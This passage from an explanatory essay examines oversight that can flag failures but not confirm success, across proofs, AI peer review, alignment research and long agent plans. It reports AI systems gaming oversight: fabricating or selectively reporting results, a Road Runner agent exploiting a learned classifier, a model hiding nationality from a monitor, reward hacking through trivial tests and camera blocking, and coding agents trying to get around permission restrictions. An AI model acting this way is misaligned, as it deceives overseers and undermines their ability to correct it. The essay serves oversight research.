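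The certificate applies only to what the specification describes. For example, the upload folder might contain a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another folder. A path that appears to stay inside the upload folder could then lead outside it, unless the specification accounts for links. The proof also doesn't establish who should be allowed to upload files.

Every proof about software depends on assumptions about the layers beneath it. The 2009 proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, showed that the kernel's C code follows its specification if the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware are correct. A proof about an upload handler written in PHP would normally assume that PHP itself works. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in PHP's tracking of upload progress became public two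 days after the October patches. The flaw could let an attacker run code on the server, and verifying the handler would not have removed it.

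## Apply the steps to scientific research

In research, as in code, an overseer can demonstrate some failures. A reviewer can redo a calculation and get a different answer, or run the published code and find that it doesn't do what the paper describes. But nobody can certify at the time that a theory is true, that an interpretation is right, or that a question was worth asking. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. A paper that assumed the aether in 1880 could have passed review by the best physicists.

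| Part of a study | What can show a failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculation or proof** | A wrong step or a counterexample | Errors in steps that nobody checked |
| **Experiment** | Code that doesn't match the paper, or a repeat with a different result | Whether the result holds under other conditions |
| **Interpretation** | A result that it can't explain | Whether another explanation fits equally well |
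| **Choice of question** | Rarely anything at the time | Whether the answer matters |

Flags also become less certain further down the table. A wrong sum is definitely an error, but a failed prediction may come from a mistaken assumption outside the theory being tested, as it did with the orbit of Uranus.

### How many errors reviewers find

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a listed error. The true share of correct objections may be higher, because Son and colleagues counted any objection that didn't match a listed error as false.

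Newer systems do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 29 of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the harder ones, found 89.7%. These figures aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, which also covers other kinds of error, such as duplicated images, and comes from a stricter grader.

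Other researchers planted errors in AI papers (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *To Err Is Human*), psychology papers (Litvak, 2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*), and papers from eight subject areas (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*). In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. *SciCoQA* (2026) covers mismatches between papers and their code.

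| Study | System | Flag recall | Flags judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Checker based on GPT-5 | 60.0% | 16.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | Not measured |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% | 13.0% |
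| *SciCoQA* | GPT-5 | 51.2% | 12.0% |

Where both rates are known, most flags are right but the systems miss many errors, so they are roughly one-sided. Today's best models are newer and may find more errors. Accuracy also varies widely by type of error. Zubeldia and colleagues found that 30% of the leading systems' objections to mathematics in astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of their general objections.

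Human reviewers let many errors through too. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at leading AI conferences and a journal. It reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. If its measured precision (0.832) and recall (0.6) held for all of these papers, the true average would be 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6, or about 6.5.

### What reviewers overlook

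Different systems miss different errors. Nguyen and colleagues raised recall to 83.3% by pooling six models, and Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors. The other seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged the missing statement, though without it a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many measures and published only the ones that worked.

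A model could learn to exploit this blind spot, because leaving something out removes the sentence a reviewer might have objected to. Training on these systems' flags would teach a research model to avoid wrong numbers, and perhaps to write vague or incomplete papers. The developer can make many omissions easy to flag by requiring every paper to list its measures, exclusions and experiments.

A reviewer with access to the right evidence may not use it. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, the coding agent Claude Code could download the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never did. Skepthical, which has to read them, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

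### Errors in AI-written research

Some failures can't be seen in the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or data they had made up, without disclosing this in the paper.

Luo and colleagues also studied how the systems choose which result to report. In each trial, a system called The AI Scientist v2 chose among five candidate experiments. When the candidates' test scores agreed with their training and validation scores, it never chose the worst candidate in 200 trials. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that this candidate had the best one, the system chose it 49% of the time. Researchers are supposed to keep test data out of such choices, because picking the best of several test scores exaggerates how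 well a method works. A reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't tell that test scores influenced the choice.

Logs and code make these failures easier to find. A language model that had only the paper was 51% accurate at judging whether the paper contained one of these failures, about as good as guessing. Accuracy rose to 74% when the model also had the logs and code. A developer who trains a research model should therefore give the overseer the full record of the work, and get that record from the software that ran the experiments instead of the research model's summary.

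Human reviewers also find it easier to reject a paper than to endorse one. In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), volunteers with access to the code, logs and raw results reviewed 140 papers written by an automated research system. They reported integrity problems, such as invented citations and unverifiable results, in 39 of the papers. Their average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when they gave the lowest rating and 3.46 when they gave the highest rating that any paper received.

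That highest rating was the threshold for acceptance, so a paper with several reviewers needed all of them to approve. Of the 45 papers with one reviewer, 14 reached the threshold, compared with only 2 of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers. A single reviewer's approval was therefore weak evidence that others would agree, let alone that the paper was right.

AI reviewers can be easier to fool. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in one study when the fabricator was trying to deceive them.

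### Why alignment research is a hard case

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Some developers hope to automate this work by having each generation of AI agents study whether the next one is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

In their version of the plan, the research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't **scheming** (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

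The argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely measure what is being assessed. Developers can't put a possibly dangerous agent where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the new agent. Experts may disagree about this, and their judgements may also be biased in the same direction, in which case asking more experts won't correct the bias.

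Training then removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers also have more work to check, because agents can produce research much faster than people can.

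Even if every individual study is sound, someone has to combine them. Studies by agents with the same training and assumptions can all share the same errors, so whoever combines them will be too confident if they treat the studies as independent.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but in alignment, people may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a misaligned agent, which could do catastrophic damage before anyone can correct the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do this kind of research reliably the first time, and that training them on human approval won't make them reliable enough.

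The claim about training has good support, since people in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted more wrong outputs after a model had trained for approval. The claim about deployment is easier to dispute, because a misaligned agent might show smaller failures first, which developers could catch and learn from. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that today's methods will keep working on models more capable than people.

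### Five studies that share an assumption

An example shows how much it matters whether studies are independent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and five studies look for signs of it. A safe agent always gets a clean result. If a study's method works, a scheming agent gets a clean result one time in three. But each method assumes that the agent can't tell it is being tested. There is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming agent always gets a clean result.

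For a single study, the chance that a scheming agent gets a clean result is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2, or about 47%. If each study could fail for its own separate reason, the chance of five clean results would be 0.47 to the fifth power, about 2.2%. But if all five rely on the same assumption, it is

0.8 × (1/3)⁵ + 0.2 ≈ 20.3%

because the assumption is either true for all of them or false for all of them. The table shows the remaining probability that the agent is scheming after every study comes back clean.

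| Clean studies | Separate assumptions | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| **5** | 2.2% | 16.9% |
| **10** | 0.05% | 16.7% |

Five more studies hardly help if they rely on the same assumption. The probability can't fall below 16.7% however many studies the developer runs, because none of them checks whether the agent recognizes tests. If other research reduced the doubt about that assumption from 20% to 5%, the original five studies would leave a probability of only 5.1%.

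No reviewer could find this problem by reading the studies one at a time, because each study's own uncertainty estimate is correct. The developer can ask what would make several of them fail at once and test that directly, but the studies may share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

### Research that people can evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Experiments can show whether some ideas work, and formal methods such as machine-checked proofs can settle others. If AI agents can safely do much of this work, it could help people automate what remains, which Carlsmith calls conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith defines it by how it can be evaluated, not by the kind of thinking that produces it.

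Automated research already works well when there is a score to improve. In an August 2026 study from Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten alignment failures. Their best method for correcting deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. It also made the model safer in a separate audit with longer conversations.

But someone still has to judge whether the score measures the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even work that seems clear-cut, such as automated testing, involves many smaller judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. One reader, replying to them, raises the problem of choosing which question to ask, and gives the example of aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had been asking whether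 the autopilot met its specification, and it took researchers from outside the field to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing.

People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research. Carlsmith distinguishes this from evaluating the output and notes that most real evaluation combines the two. For example, a doctor usually trusts a blood test without repeating the analysis because the laboratory has a good record. A developer could build a similar record for a research agent by giving it problems that people solved after its training cutoff, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. If the agent reached the right conclusion on 95 of 100 such problems, that would be real evidence of success, which a pass from a one-sided overseer can't provide. But like results on other checkable tasks, this record may not predict its performance on the hardest questions,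 which have no solved examples.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Plans to automate alignment research depend partly on checking research being easier than doing it. In the 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that checking is easier and proposed building a model just good enough at alignment research to help align its more capable successors. Critics doubt that people can reliably recognize good alignment research.

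One argument in the exchange that followed is that an evaluator can reject many good proposals, as long as it accepts no bad ones. Accepting a bad proposal is the worse error, since it could lead to the deployment of a dangerous model, while rejecting a good one wastes some work. But accepting no bad proposals requires recognizing every bad one, which a one-sided overseer can't do. Such an overseer is better at avoiding the less serious error, because it rarely rejects a good proposal.

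Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are sound, and a reviewer accepts all 10 and catches 71.6% of the unsound ones, the best recall in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The reviewer then also accepts about 26 unsound proposals. A stricter reviewer who rejected half of the sound proposals but caught 99% of the unsound ones would do far better, accepting about five sound proposals and one unsound one. But, as with rewarding only the most confident passes, stricter reviewing works only if unsound proposals look worse to the reviewer than sound ones.

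More computation can raise recall when misses are partly random. On SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. If all the errors had been equally likely to be found and the runs had been independent, four runs would have found 55.7%, so some errors were much harder for o3 than others. When Litvak ran the same models three times on the psychology papers, the extra runs found no more errors.

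Repeated runs also produce more false flags. Jayaram and colleagues describe a reviewer that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. Ten independent runs would find it at least once about 65% of the time, but someone would have to read about 100 objections. It is often better to use the computation for a different kind of check, such as repeating an experiment or reading the cited papers. No number of runs can reveal a flaw that every available check misses, or settle whether an honesty test measures honesty.

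The model producing the research can use more computation too. Suppose it has no sound proposal and submits ten unsound ones, each with an independent 28.4% chance of getting past the reviewer. At least one will pass 96.5% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.5% of unsound proposals. A developer should therefore limit how many times a model can submit and show reviewers its rejected attempts, so they can see how many failures came before the proposal that passed.

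## Apply the steps to long plans

When an agent spends weeks or months on a plan, an overseer can often see a bad step as soon as the agent takes it, but may not learn whether the plan succeeded until long after the last step. Some failures are also permanent. Nobody can restore deleted records that have no backup, whereas a developer can patch an insecure program and a journal can retract a paper.

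### A plan in which every step passes

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a cheaper database provider. A reviewer checks each step just before the agent takes it:

1. List everything in the old database.
2. Open an account with the new provider.
3. Leave the records of closed accounts where they are, because the website never reads them.
4. Write a program to copy the other records.
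5. Test the program on 1,000 records.
6. Copy the records.
7. Confirm that both databases hold the same number of open accounts.
8. Switch the website to the new database.
9. Watch for errors for 30 days.
10. Delete the old database, because nothing has used it for 30 days.

Each step is reasonable on its own, and the reviewer passes all ten. The website works and the company's bill falls. Eight months later, tax inspectors ask for the closed accounts. The only copy was in the old database, and the old provider has since erased its backups.

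Steps 3 and 10 were harmful only in combination. Someone reading the whole plan could have caught the problem by asking where the closed accounts would end up. A reviewer who saw only step 10 and a month of logs would have had no reason to object.

Objecting to single steps can still prevent harm, and it shows the model which action to avoid. But a reviewer who looks at one step at a time can also flag a good step whose purpose becomes clear only later. It makes sense to review the whole plan before the agent starts and again before any irreversible step, since the agent may have changed the plan by then.

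### How misses accumulate

Single bad steps can also get past the reviewer. If an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of those, 1% of all steps are missed failures. If the misses are independent, the chance that a ten-step plan contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

| Steps that are missed failures | 10-step plan | 100-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 9.6% | 63.4% |
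| **0.1%** | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A reviewer who seems reliable on single steps can therefore let a bad step into most long plans. If the misses cluster in the same plans, fewer plans contain one. But if the misses are systematic, the model may learn to produce more of the bad steps that the reviewer misses, which would push the rate above 1%. False flags also accumulate, so a reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of good steps will interrupt about 10% of good ten-step plans.

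This calculation leaves out failures like the lost accounts, where no single step was bad.

### Wait for the outcome

A developer could avoid these problems by judging plans by their results, which can show success as well as failure. But a bad plan can succeed by luck. If the inspectors had never come, the company might still think the move went well.

The main drawback is that this evidence is scarce. By the rule of three used earlier for batches without flags, the developer would need about 300 plans without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% fail. Those plans would supply 3,000 verdicts on single steps within weeks, but only 300 on outcomes, eight months later. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Each outcome also covers ten steps at once, so it doesn't show which of them to change, and with each failure a real company loses its records.

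### Learn from interventions

Researchers in games and robotics have trained agents on interventions by a person who watches the agent act and steps in when something is going wrong. Each intervention counts as a flag, and a stretch without one counts as a pass.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch agents learn three Atari games. The person blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as letting the Coyote catch Road Runner, and the agent received a penalty for trying it. After about 4.5 hours, a classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions took over.

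Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell by a factor of 50 but did not stop. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level for extra points, which rewarded it for finding deaths that the classifier missed. After 16 million frames, it got past an early version of the classifier by waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the classifier's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

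Penalties alone never completely stopped agents from causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agents kept forgetting what they had learned about catastrophes. So if a failure would be permanent, the overseer has to be able to block the action as well as penalize it.

The human time needed can be estimated as

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

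For Pong, the watching time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. But a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would need at least a year of watching.

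They also chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point can come hundreds of frames before the loss, and by the time of the loss it is too late to intervene. Long plans have the same problem, as the company found when it looked for its closed accounts.

### When an intervention is the only penalty

The Atari agents also earned points from the game. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removed this other source of reward. It gives a robot −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step.

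Reinforcement learning then passes the penalty back to earlier steps that made the takeover more likely. Suppose a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, while one trained to avoid interventions can learn not to get so close. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) had used a similar idea to teach a robot to navigate pavements. The robot predicted which actions would make its human monitor disengage it, avoided them, and did better than robots trained by imitation or by other reinforcement learning methods.

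With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes and then succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. In simulation, Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing of the interventions matters. The table shows average scores, where a reference expert scores 100.

| Simulated task | Interventions mostly after poor actions | Interventions at random |
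|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| Walking | 103.8 | 67.1 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 |

Random interventions carry no information about which actions are bad, so the robots trained with them probably learned from the rest of the training data. That data included a small starting set and the actions the simulated expert took after taking over, so even RLIF does not learn from objections alone.

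Real people may not intervene at the moments RLIF assumes. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots. The robot's latest action was about as good just before an intervention as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. People were therefore objecting to a stretch of behaviour, while RLIF penalized only its last step. When four people supervised robots on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time. This was a small test, but it suggests that the real-robot results may depend on the task and the supervisor.

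The same finding suggests that a robot can't avoid every penalty by doing nothing. If people intervene when progress stalls, they will flag an idle robot too.

Other methods spread the objection over more steps. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalizes several steps before an intervention, with the largest penalty on the last. It penalizes only the first few interventions in each attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for completing the task. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead extends the objection to future steps. It predicts where the agent was heading and trains the agent to prefer the person's correction in those situations too. The prediction has to reach far enough ahead to cover the dangerous situations, but not so far that the correction no longer fits.

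A larger penalty isn't a substitute for better timing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), raising the penalty made a simulated running robot safer but worse at its task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method uses a person's corrections as hints about what to try and adds a small bonus for them. On a task in which two robot arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, it succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the best earlier method never finished the task. But the method also needs a reward for success, which a one-sided overseer can't reliably supply.

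Long plans also need ongoing monitoring. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of this work to a second learned agent, which decides when to step in and when to hand back control, with a human in reserve. This saves human labour, but the Road Runner agent's trick shows the risk of training a model against a learned overseer.

### Score each step by foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to set up a failure several steps in advance, because an early step gets credit for the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this credit. The name stands for **myopic optimization with non-myopic approval**. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the two methods choose an action at step *t* to maximize:

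- Ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T
- MONA: *r*ₜ + approvalₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the immediate reward, *T* is the last step, and approvalₜ is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The optimization accounts for later effects only through this prediction. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan if the overseer can see why each step helps.

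Suppose the company had trained its agent on many such moves and rewarded it for lower bills at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give credit for leaving the closed accounts behind whenever that helped lower a bill. MONA would give credit for this step only if the overseer expected it to be useful. An overseer who didn't foresee the loss might still approve the step, but training would not search for combinations of steps that lower the bill in ways the overseer doesn't understand.

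Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where ordinary reinforcement learning leads to cheating over several steps.

In the first experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Each step looked fine, because the tests were correct and the program passed them, but the program didn't sort. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests. The researchers had told the model to program badly at first, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain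 is weak evidence of how much MONA would help in ordinary use.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decisions.

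The third was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and get double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original study's released data, the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and in none after MONA. With MONA, the agent did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

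### What MONA costs

In the loan environment, a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and a decision rule that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4, and ordinary training scored more. The designers didn't want the extra reward in this case, but MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Partly because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

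MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write a program that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers. MONA doesn't remove bad habits the model already has from other training, either.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The hidden hints returned because hinting at nationality led the copy to make the rewarded decision. A developer who uses real outcomes to correct the overseer's scores may therefore bring back the problem MONA is meant to solve.

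The harder problem for a one-sided overseer is that approval requires judging which steps are useful, and flags alone don't show that. When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval from the grid environment, the agent had to optimize over more steps to complete the task at all. Approval doesn't have to be perfect, though. Even with very noisy approval, they still found a planning horizon at which the agent did well without cheating.

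Those grid experiments computed approval from a policy that already solved the task correctly. Heath replaced this ideal overseer with classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

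### Choose where to stop the agent

Someone supervising an agent can shorten the horizon, keep steps reversible, or add checkpoints where a failure would show.

**Shorter horizons** limit how far the agent can plan around the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. The developer can also count rewards from a few steps ahead during training. In the grid environment, this usually made the agent more capable, but also made cheating more likely. A short horizon requires more reviewing and produces fewer plans whose value emerges late.

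**Reversible steps** let overseers see the outcomes while they can still undo the step. The company could make the old database read-only and keep it for several years, so that the inspectors' request would be an inconvenience instead of a disaster. This requires storage and gives up part of the savings that motivated the move. Some steps can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

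**Checkpoints** can reveal a failure while someone can still fix it. Before step 10, the company could pick 20 records at random from the list made in step 1 and ask the agent to retrieve them from the new database. If closed accounts make up a fifth of the list, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The reviewer would then see that a record is missing, without having to notice how steps 3 and 10 interact. A checkpoint that catches 80% of the bad steps the reviewer missed would also reduce the chance that a ten-step plan still contains one from 9.6% to about 2%.

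An automatic checker can also review every action before it runs. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a small model that allows a coding agent's next action, redirects it or pauses the agent. The small model learned from a teacher model that had access to the outcomes of past attempts, which is one way to use late outcomes to judge early steps. With this checker, one agent solved 44% of software problems, up from 30%. But if some past successes came from cheating, the checker could learn to approve the steps that led to them.

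A checkpoint works only if the agent stops there. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a coding agent that can't edit a file, finds that the system's administrator owns it, and then fails to change the permissions. By the fifth step it has enough evidence to conclude that only a person with more authority can help, but current agents tend to keep looking for a way around the restriction. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards finishing the task. The company should therefore withhold the permission to delete the old database until a person has seen the retrieved records, even though the agent may then wait days for someone to look.
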